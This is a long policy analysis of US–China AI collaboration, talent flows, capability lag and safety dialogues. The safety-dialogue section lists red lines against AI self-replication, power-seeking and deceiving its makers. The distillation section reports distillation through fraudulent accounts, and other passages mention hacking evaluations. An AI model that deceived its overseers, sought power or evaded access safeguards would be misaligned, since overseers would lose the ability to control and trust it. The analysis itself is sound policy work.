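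The team also checked whether Chinese firms produced more breakthroughs in the three years after hiring inventors from the United States. They did between 2008 and 2013, but the link weakened sharply afterwards, which fits the idea that Chinese firms had less to learn as they approached the frontier. The link was very weak in both periods when the team counted only patents by the newcomers' colleagues. Even the early link may overstate the benefit of hiring, since a firm that recruits abroad is probably also spending more on research.

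Missing data are a bigger problem, because the team inferred careers from LinkedIn and similar Chinese sites and found profiles for about 65% of critical-technology patents. If inventors without profiles had American experience as often as the rest, a measured share of 10% would mean a true share of about 15%. The true share could be higher if China hides its most valuable recruits, and according to the slides, chip experts have reportedly filed patents under aliases. Coverage is better for breakthrough AI patents, at 77%.

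The breakthrough test also leaves out people who studied in the United States but never worked for a large company there. The value of the patents is also disputed. Lerner and colleagues found no fall in quality, but in *Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that Chinese universities commercialise few of their patents and file few abroad.

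Counting the inventors on patents also understates what a founder contributes. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight ones. But Liang Wenfeng studied at Zhejiang University and founded a company of similar standing, so American training isn't required to build one.

### Studying abroad and working abroad

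If tacit knowledge comes from practice, a job abroad should teach more of it than a degree there. Qiao, Ascani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Returnees and Innovation*, using data from 2002 to 2016 on 2,499 companies listed on Chinese stock markets. They compared the share of returnees on each company's staff with the number of patents it applied for.

Work experience abroad mattered more than education. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of employees who had worked abroad was associated with 15.5% more patent applications. The equivalent figure for technical specialists was 3.2%. Returning managers made no difference to Chinese patents, but companies with more of them obtained more patents in the United States, perhaps because managers decide where to file.

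The effects look too large to be purely causal. An increase of 0.22 percentage points in the share of staff who were returnees of any kind, or 22 people in a company of 10,000, went with 17% more patent applications. Those returnees may have taught their colleagues a great deal, but companies already expanding their research also likely hired more returnees. Qiao and colleagues controlled for many company characteristics and used earlier staffing to predict later patents, but they still advise caution about treating the link as causal.

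The benefit appeared mainly in large state-owned companies, whereas Barabuffi and colleagues found that joint papers helped regions where private companies do most of the research. This may be because state-owned companies had more outdated practices for a returnee to fix. The data include the years from 2008 to 2013, when Lerner and colleagues found a stronger link between hiring from the United States and breakthroughs, but they end in 2016.

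For frontier AI, the comparison suggests that an engineer who leaves an American AI company carries more useful know-how than a new graduate. Limits on co-authorship wouldn't affect that engineer, which is one reason laboratories also vet their staff.

### The researchers who stay in the United States

Chinese researchers who stay in the United States add to the American lead. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 people who had earned their first degrees in China, were working at US institutions in 2019 and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS conference. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had left for China and three were elsewhere. This sample is a better measure of retention than the DeepSeek sample because it starts with people in the United States and tracks where they went.

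Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, more than half of those at large firms such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. Another 40 were professors, who train the next generation. "The US AI industry is the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent," Sheehan said in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). According to Paulson Institute figures, graduates of Chinese universities made up 27% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 and 38% in 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports the 2022 figure.

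Chinese doctoral graduates across science and engineering also tend to stay in the United States. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) cites official data showing that 83% of Chinese citizens who earned US doctorates in 2017–2019 were still there in 2023. Among earlier graduates, 85–95% stayed at least five years.

Retention looks lower over longer periods. Shvadron and colleagues found that about 10% of US-trained scientists of all nationalities leave within five years and 25% within 15, and that 20–30% of those in AI leave within 15. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* finds that Chinese AI researchers who return tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorates. Some of the 87 may therefore still leave.

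More scientists are returning to China. According to Times Higher Education, a Stanford study counted 31 scientists moving to China from abroad in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. But far more Chinese scientists were working abroad by 2022, so the count doesn't show how much more likely each one was to return.

It is also unclear whether the best people leave. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the ten who returned as very high-impact. Two founded companies, two took leading jobs at technology giants and five became professors at top universities. But a few famous returnees can easily hide the overall pattern. Among US-trained scientists in general, those who stayed at least five years had slightly more citations than those who left, and their papers led to more patents.

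The number of Chinese researchers coming to the United States may change more than the number leaving. A larger share of the Chinese authors at NeurIPS had stayed in China in 2022 than in 2019, and Flynn and colleagues found that fewer Chinese students were starting American doctorates. Researchers who train in China don't bring back know-how from American laboratories, but they also don't become the Google engineers and professors that American AI relies on.

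## Comparing joint research with the other routes by which capabilities spread

A Chinese laboratory that wants an American technique can work with American researchers, hire someone who knows it, read papers, or query an American model through a paid account. The time Chinese laboratories take to catch up reflects all these routes together, so it is the starting point for judging how much joint research adds.

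### How far the best Chinese models trail

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The calculation is:

lag = today's date − date when a closed model first reached the same score

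The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. If a company releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind at launch, the lag grows from two months to six before the next release. It therefore averages four months, twice the lag at launch.

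Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses such an average. For each day it takes the best Chinese model's score on its own index and finds the last date on which the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI (2026)), instead estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task so that they best fit this formula:

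chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

It then compares the model with the trend in US capability over time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by the length of the tasks they can finish. The best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months.

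| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | 8 |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 3 |

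Comparing open and closed models is a fair proxy for comparing China and the United States, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading US models are closed.

Some of the disagreement comes from whether a tie counts as catching up. Epoch AI's four-month estimate would be six months if an open model had to beat the closed model's score rather than match it. The average gap in that period was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months, so the four-month estimate looks low.

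The choice of tests matters more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with US models that were two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, estimated a lag of eight months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, they scored 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, also found open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones.

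Developers can prepare for tests they have seen, which probably explains much of this. But Chinese models also seem weaker in particular skills. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a public test of hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in 20 on average. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers a wider set of hacking tests.

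A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is a lag of about three months behind American models on well-known tests, and perhaps six to nine months on tests that are harder to prepare for. Both figures compare publicly released models. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

### Why a narrowing gap does not clear collaboration

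Chinese laboratories took 14 months to beat GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Epoch AI's averages show the lag for open models growing from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could widen to nine months as the United States tightens export controls and cracks down on distillation. The gap therefore narrowed quickly until early 2025, but the measures differ on its direction since then.

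US–China collaboration on critical technologies shrank throughout this period, which suggests joint research wasn't essential to catching up. But, as with China's rise in highly cited papers, progress might have been even faster without the decline. Suppose the lag fell from 14 months to four, but would have fallen to three if no research ties had been cut. Cutting those ties would have added a month to the lag, even though collaboration and the lag fell together.

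The skills people learn through collaboration also outlast it. Someone who learned to run large experiments with American partners in 2016 can still do it in 2026, so a fall in new joint papers takes years to reduce know-how. And ties in AI may have weakened less than the totals for all technologies suggest, since the number of joint US–China papers at NeurIPS rose slightly in 2025.

Before 2020, nobody could rent access to a highly capable language model, and companies released few large models for download. Both routes have since opened up, and they may have replaced whatever joint research used to supply.

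A firmer conclusion from the lag is that new collaboration could save only a limited amount of time. Suppose a leading Chinese laboratory now matches American models six months after their release without a joint project. A project that shared everything on the day of release could save it at most six months. If the American company had kept the model to itself for two months before release, and its partner learned the method at once, the project could save at most eight. A joint paper between universities would save far less.

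This ceiling applies only to laboratories that are already close behind.

### Papers and code

Published research spreads ideas and, when it includes code, a working version of the method. It is available to every reader the day it appears, but papers leave out some details.

The history of GPT-3 shows how far other developers could get with a published method. OpenAI described the model in a detailed paper in May 2020. Ben Cottier traced what happened next in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, a 2022 study for the research group Rethink Priorities. A few well-funded companies built comparable models fairly soon, but Meta did not release a model of the same size for researchers to download, OPT-175B, until two years after the paper. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to building such a model was access to computing power, followed by engineering expertise.

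Frontier companies in the United States now publish much less about how they train their models, so papers contain fewer of their newest methods. Competitors can still learn from papers that something is possible and roughly how it works, and that alone saves them months of work on approaches that fail.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model gives its users the finished capability without the know-how that produced it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model within hours of its release and train it further for other purposes. But Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full training-data information that the usual definition of open source requires. A laboratory that downloads the weights can study the model's design but still has to work out how to make the next model.

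American open-weight models once gave Chinese developers capabilities close to the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed model when it came out in 2024. Open-weight capabilities now spread mostly from China to the US. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model in December 2026, matched a score that closed models had reached 177 days earlier. That put it about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a leading Chinese laboratory gains little from downloading Ergo.

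Releasing a model's weights is the fastest way to spread its capabilities beyond the company that built it. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Four closed models had already done it, but their owners can withdraw access or add safeguards. Once a company releases weights, other people can keep copies that it doesn't control.

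### Distillation through paid access

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when rivals distill their models, which the companies' terms of service forbid.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and it repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. That month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.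 It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

DeepSeek has denied part of this. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, its researchers said that they had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs. They acknowledged that web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned from them indirectly. This reply came before Anthropic's accusation and doesn't address it. Fortune (2026) also questioned where standard industry practice ends and misconduct begins. That distinction matters for law and policy, but permission doesn't affect how much a model learns from another model's outputs.

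The best evidence of how much a model can learn from another model's outputs comes from DeepSeek's authorised use of the technique with its own model, R1. Its researchers trained a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated with R1. The model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest. A Qwen model of the same size that was given R1's kind of training instead, without R1's examples, solved 47%.

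16 million exchanges are enough to make a real difference if many of them were useful for training. A small model learning from a much stronger one has a lot of room to improve, but a laboratory whose model is only three months behind the frontier should gain less, and nobody outside these companies has shown how much less. A laboratory also can't learn how to run a large training job from distillation, and it can't start distilling another model until that model is available to use.

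tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into what is homegrown and what derives from the United States. They list smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returnees, and help from US models as the American sources. They single out distillation because its influence may be large and it is relatively easy to restrict. Joint research isn't on their list. That is a judgement by two writers, but it shows how minor a route some people who study the gap consider it to be.

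### Hiring and theft

Hiring brings in tacit knowledge, but new employees can pass on only what they personally understand, and recruiting someone from a frontier company takes months.

How much capability theft spreads depends on what the thief takes. Stolen weights would deliver a complete capability, possibly before the public knew it existed. If the thief takes documents describing methods, the recipient still needs engineers who can make them work. In the best documented case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI while building a business in China.

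The verdict established that Ding took the files, but prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone had used them to build a better AI system. So even this case provides no estimate of the time saved. Theft is also hard to measure because successful thefts may never be discovered.

### How reasoning models spread

Independent discovery is the easiest route to miss, because a laboratory that works something out for itself looks from the outside like one that copied it. Several routes can be checked against the timeline of the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

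| Date | Event | What became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes DeepSeekMath | A cheaper way to train models by rewarding correct answers |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini | The general approach and its results, but not the recipe or the models' full reasoning |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of R1 to users | Evidence that a second company could do it |
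| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | The weights and a paper explaining the training |

DeepSeek released a preview of R1 69 days after OpenAI announced o1, and the full model after 130 days. By then, R1 was slightly behind the frontier. It scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for o1-mini and 143 for the full version of o1, which came out in December.

Public information clearly helped DeepSeek build R1. OpenAI had announced that rewarding a model for good reasoning worked, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. DeepSeek already had a suitable training method, developed with researchers from Tsinghua and Peking universities. The R1 paper describes a first version that learned to reason from rewards, without worked examples to imitate. Other groups soon got the same approach to work on small models, so a laboratory could train a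 model to reason this way without distilling OpenAI's o1. Whether DeepSeek also used some of OpenAI's outputs remains in dispute.

No cross-border joint project appears in this history. The R1 paper lists DeepSeek as its only institution, and ten weeks is very little time to set up a joint project and learn a method from it. American know-how could still have helped in less visible ways, since informal contacts don't appear in a paper's list of institutions and about a quarter of DeepSeek's authors may have had a US affiliation at some point.

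A comparison with American companies supports the same conclusion. The newsletter Interconnects notes that DeepSeek released a reasoning model faster than many of them did. Anthropic's first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out five weeks after DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's staff lived near OpenAI's and had worked with some of them, and the company could easily hire more people from OpenAI. If personal contact had been the main bottleneck, Anthropic should have had a large advantage. It may have had other priorities, but contact evidently wasn't enough to put it ahead.

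Reasoning models can't stand for every capability. They were unusually easy to reproduce because the central idea was simple and computers can check answers in mathematics and programming automatically. A method for keeping a huge training run stable might take much longer to rediscover. Kimi K3 is a useful second example because Interconnects attributes it to good execution on data, algorithms and other known areas rather than a quick response to one new idea. Its developer, Moonshot, had far fewer resources than its American rivals.

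### Computing power as a limit

A laboratory needs enough computing power to turn know-how into a capability, but better methods reduce the amount needed for a given result over time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference in computing. Chinese laboratories that wait can apparently reach an earlier American level with much less computing.

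An invented example shows when a partner's advice on saving computing power would shorten the wait. A capability takes 100 units of computing in month 0, and general progress halves that requirement every six months. A laboratory with 25 units will get there in month 12. If an American partner shares a trick in month 0 that halves the requirement again, the laboratory will get there in month 6. The benefit depends on when the trick would have become public anyway:

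| Trick becomes public | Arrival without the partner | Arrival with the partner | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Month 12 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Month 9 | Month 9 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |

In the last row, the partner's help arrives three months before publication, but the laboratory can't use it until month 6. A shortage of chips can thus cancel the advantage of hearing early about work that will be published, as most university research is, but not the advantage of learning a lasting company secret. Some know-how, such as how to coordinate 100,000 chips, is of little use to a laboratory that has 10,000.

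Computing power limits the use of open-weight models much less. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, which is too much for a laptop but fits on a large rented server. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips in the cloud. A university that could not afford to train such a model can therefore still use one.

### Ranking the routes

The ranking below is for a leading Chinese laboratory in late 2026. It orders the routes by how much closing each one alone would probably delay the laboratory in reaching a new American capability.

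| Rank | Route | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Public papers, code and announcements | Data on dates from the R1 case; the rank itself is a judgement |
| 2 | Distillation | Judgement, supported by data on volume and on small models |
| 3 | Hiring | Judgement; career records don't show when a capability arrived |
| 4 | Theft | Judgement, with very wide uncertainty |
| 5 | Joint research | Judgement; data on the lag limit what new projects could add |
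| 6 | American open-weight models | Data: the best one trails the best Chinese one by about three months |

Independent discovery is unranked because the laboratory relies on it when the other routes are unavailable. The better the laboratory's own researchers are, the less time the other routes can save. By 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot had shown that they could do original work, so the six other routes probably save less time than they would have in 2015.

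The order of the middle four could easily be wrong. Theft of unreleased weights ranks fourth because it is likely to succeed only rarely, though a single theft would save more time than years of distillation. Joint research ranks low mainly because most of it happens at universities and ends in a published paper. A project that gave outside researchers daily access to a frontier company's training methods would rank near the top, alongside hiring.

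A university or start-up in a country with little AI research of its own would gain the most from open-weight models, which provide within days capabilities it could not build itself. Joint research might well come second, because such a group has few experienced people who can work out what papers omit.

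## Judging whether joint research builds safety norms and trust

Joint research probably saves a leading Chinese laboratory little time, so a small safety benefit would be enough to justify it. Its supporters say researchers who work together agree on technical standards, learn what the other side can do and get to know people they could call in a crisis. They also hope these contacts lead laboratories and governments to behave more safely. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often offer evidence for one as proof of another.

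### Four benefits and the evidence each would need

| Benefit | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- |
| Shared technical standards | Regulators or companies in both countries adopt the same definition or test, and documents trace it to the joint work |
| Knowledge of what the other side can do | Participants predict the other country's models and policies better than similar experts who did not take part |
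| Personal channels for use in a crisis | Someone uses a contact during an incident, and the call changes what either side does |
| Changed behaviour | A laboratory or state gives up something it would otherwise have done |

Joint research can produce one benefit without the others. For example, two countries might adopt the same test of a model's hacking ability, yet both keep releasing models that score highly on it.

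Selection bias is a problem here, as it was for joint papers. People who volunteer for safety dialogues already care about safety, so if their laboratories are unusually careful, the dialogues may not be the cause.

### What the unofficial channels have produced

Unofficial dialogue means talks between experts from rival countries who don't formally represent their governments. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus essay by Yaqi Li, surveys the main US–China channels.

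The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI in October 2019. Private foundations fund it, and the partners have held twelve rounds, continuing through a pandemic and two changes of US president. The most tangible output is a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security, published in August 2024 and last updated in January 2026.

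A glossary helps because two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. One may take "human control" to mean that a person approves each strike, while the other takes it to mean that a person can call a strike off. But Li points out that there is no process for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the US standards agency. The glossary could become a shared standard, but for now it is a reference work.

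The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group has met five times since October 2023. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this.

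The red line on cyberattacks is a rough test of whether the statement changed behaviour. Companies have kept building models that are good at hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April 2026, showed "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities", according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Companies may be more careful about releasing such models because scientists warned them, but the warnings came from many places, and nobody has traced a decision to the Beijing meeting.

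The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. It has 88 signatories from 11 countries, including Chinese and American researchers. The document divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. It also identifies work that rivals can share without giving away much competitive advantage, such as some methods of evaluating models, and compares this to aircraft makers sharing safety information. The signatories agreed on which research would be useful but still have to do it.

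### How much joint safety research exists

Li calls all this "research cooperation" and argues that it intensified while cooperation between the governments broke down. The label covers very different activities. Definitions, statements and lists of priorities are useful, but none of them involved Americans and Chinese running an experiment together. Joint experiments would pass tacit knowledge between the two sides and let each check the other's results instead of taking them on trust.

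A rough calculation suggests how much joint technical work there might be. ETO's data include about 46,000 joint US–China AI papers in a decade, and ETO has estimated that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. If safety researchers work across the Pacific as often as their colleagues do:

46,000 × 0.02 = 920 papers in ten years, or about 90 a year

The true figure could be well above or below this. ETO also defines safety broadly, including work on making image classifiers robust to noise. Joint papers about the risks of frontier systems must be a small part of the total.

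The best record of joint technical work comes from government safety institutes, mostly those of allied countries. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. A wider network of institutes formed that November with ten founding members, not including China. In one of its exercises, members tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A single institute would have struggled to find this, because it would have lacked native speakers to write the prompts and judge the answers.

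These exercises are reasonable evidence for shared standards, since the institutes had to agree on how to run and score a test before comparing results. They don't help much in judging whether joint testing builds trust between rivals, because the members mostly trusted each other already. The network has also lost some of its original purpose, and Li notes that it dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025.

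British and American testers could measure Kimi K3's hacking ability without its Chinese developer's cooperation, because its weights were public. Americans can therefore learn much about Chinese models' abilities without dialogue, which mostly adds knowledge of plans, unreleased systems and how Chinese officials think. Chinese testers, by contrast, can query the leading American models only through paid access, and often only by getting round restrictions.

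### The official talks since May 2026

An official framework for AI followed in 2026, though it still has little substance. Li's essay had doubted that one would follow under the current US administration.

The process began with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Beijing in May. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two governments planned a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. Four months later, the governments still had not signed an agreement, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

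The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese state media report *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). There, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The negotiators left chip export controls out of the discussion, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

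Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House later that week. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements side by side. They match almost word for word, except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the Chinese text calls it AI. The terms differed even though unofficial experts had worked on a shared AI glossary for seven years. Yet the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the American term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

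In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on pre-release testing of advanced models, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. This would be the first part of the official talks to resemble technical cooperation. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Officials held a separate session that month, but neither government appears to have published the results. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

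The most specific commitment concerns weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newer agreement is weak evidence of changed behaviour, because neither country had announced plans to let AI start a major operation alone, and no published arrangement lets either check on the other. It also came from leaders and trade negotiators. Experts in the unofficial dialogues had discussed military AI for years and may have made the agreement easier to reach, but showing that would take memos, drafts or testimony from the people involved.

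The incident channel is also hard to assess. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said what kind of incident would justify an alert. Public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Even a well-run channel would have to overcome a problem of incentives. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe it in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). Reporting a failure makes everyone safer, but whoever reports it bears the cost and may reveal a weakness to attackers. Suppose each report costs the sender 2 points and is worth 3 to the receiver:

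| | B reports | B stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reports | A +1, B +1 | A −2, B +3 |
| A stays silent | A +3, B −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A scores 2 points more by staying silent, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and score nothing, although both would gain if both reported. Repeated dealings can change this. If B stops reporting once it catches A hiding an incident, A gains 2 points now but loses 1 point on every later occasion, so A does better by reporting if it expects more than two later occasions. Joint work could plausibly build trust this way, but only if each side can tell when the other has kept quiet. Regular contact between technical staff could help by making incidents harder to hide.

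### What the Pugwash conferences achieved

The AI channels are too new to show whether contacts between scientists can change what rival states do. The Pugwash conferences have a much longer record, which historians have compared with documents from both sides. The conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from East and West met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Participants came as individuals, although the Soviet authorities chose which Soviet scientists could go. They exchanged technical arguments about arms control but not weapon designs.

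One early idea was a way to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which the Soviet Union saw as spying. In September 1962, at a Pugwash meeting in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", to reduce the need for visits. Within about three months the idea had reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who in December offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. But the Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 left out underground tests, so it didn't need the black boxes.

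The case for real influence is stronger on missile defence. At a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse. If one country could shoot down 100 incoming missiles, its rival would build at least 100 more to be sure of getting through, and both would have spent heavily without becoming safer. Soviet participants at first found it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon, and the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, made the same point to President Johnson as late as June 1967. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

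Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Soviet archives and interviews to argue that contacts between scientists contributed to this change. To make such a case, a historian has to show that the scientists' argument reached Soviet officials before the policy changed, that the scientists had access to the leadership, and that their argument, rather than something else, persuaded the leaders. Evangelista found that access mattered most. The Soviet system was hard for outsiders to influence, but power was so concentrated that a scientist who convinced someone at the top could change policy quickly.

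Other causes also contributed. Moscow's own missile defence system was expensive and performed poorly. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who took no part in Pugwash, wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of a joint halt to missile defences, so Soviet scientists could evidently reach that conclusion without hearing it from Americans. In June 1968 the US Senate voted to fund an American system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready for talks, which suggests that fear of an American lead affected the timing.

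The formula for counterfactual speed-up applies to norms as well as capabilities. The Pugwash conferences probably brought the case against missile defence to Moscow sooner, and ensured that both the United States and the Soviet Union had people who understood it when negotiations began. Without the conferences, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty might still have been signed, but perhaps some years later.

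Pugwash also led to a crisis channel between Washington and Hanoi. In the summer of 1967, Herbert Marcovitch, a French biologist whom Henry Kissinger knew through the conferences, helped carry messages between the two governments about ending the bombing of North Vietnam. The effort failed that October. Much of its promise had come from an older friendship between the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, and Raymond Aubrac, who accompanied Marcovitch and had once hosted Ho at his house. Pugwash contacts made the channel possible, but they couldn't produce an agreement that the governments didn't want.

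The closest Cold War parallel to joint AI safety research came later and outside Pugwash. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The scientists shared measurements of how the ground there carries shock waves, which are useful for detecting bomb tests but not for building bombs. The project showed that the Soviet government would allow foreign monitors on its soil, which Western sceptics had doubted. But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was already seeking a test ban, so the project may have been more a result of his policy than a cause of it.

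### Talk without changed conduct

Sceptics of the AI dialogues can point out that seven years of meetings have produced only documents and further meetings. In the same week that Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, and Trump said he opposed strong regulation. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a similar contrast in September, when officials held their first dialogue while Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

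Li's explanation is that the unofficial dialogues involve the wrong people. Private foundations concerned with safety fund them, while think tanks concerned with strategic competition brief Congress, and few people belong to both groups. Chinese experts are closer to those in power, which Evangelista's work suggests is an advantage, but this also makes foreigners wonder whether a Chinese co-author's views are independent. China's AI Development and Safety Research Network, founded in February 2025, includes two agencies with direct government ties.

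Defenders reasonably reply that norms take time. Eight years passed between the argument in India and the missile treaty. But they could say the same after any number of fruitless meetings, so the claim is useful only if they also name a result to check, such as whether NIST and its Chinese counterpart have adopted any of the glossary's definitions by an agreed date.

### Intelligence gathering

The second benefit, knowledge of the other side, is hard to separate from spying. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going", Chow reports. Chu added that a country that shuts itself out of them also loses the chance to understand and exploit its rival's vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity in American participants.

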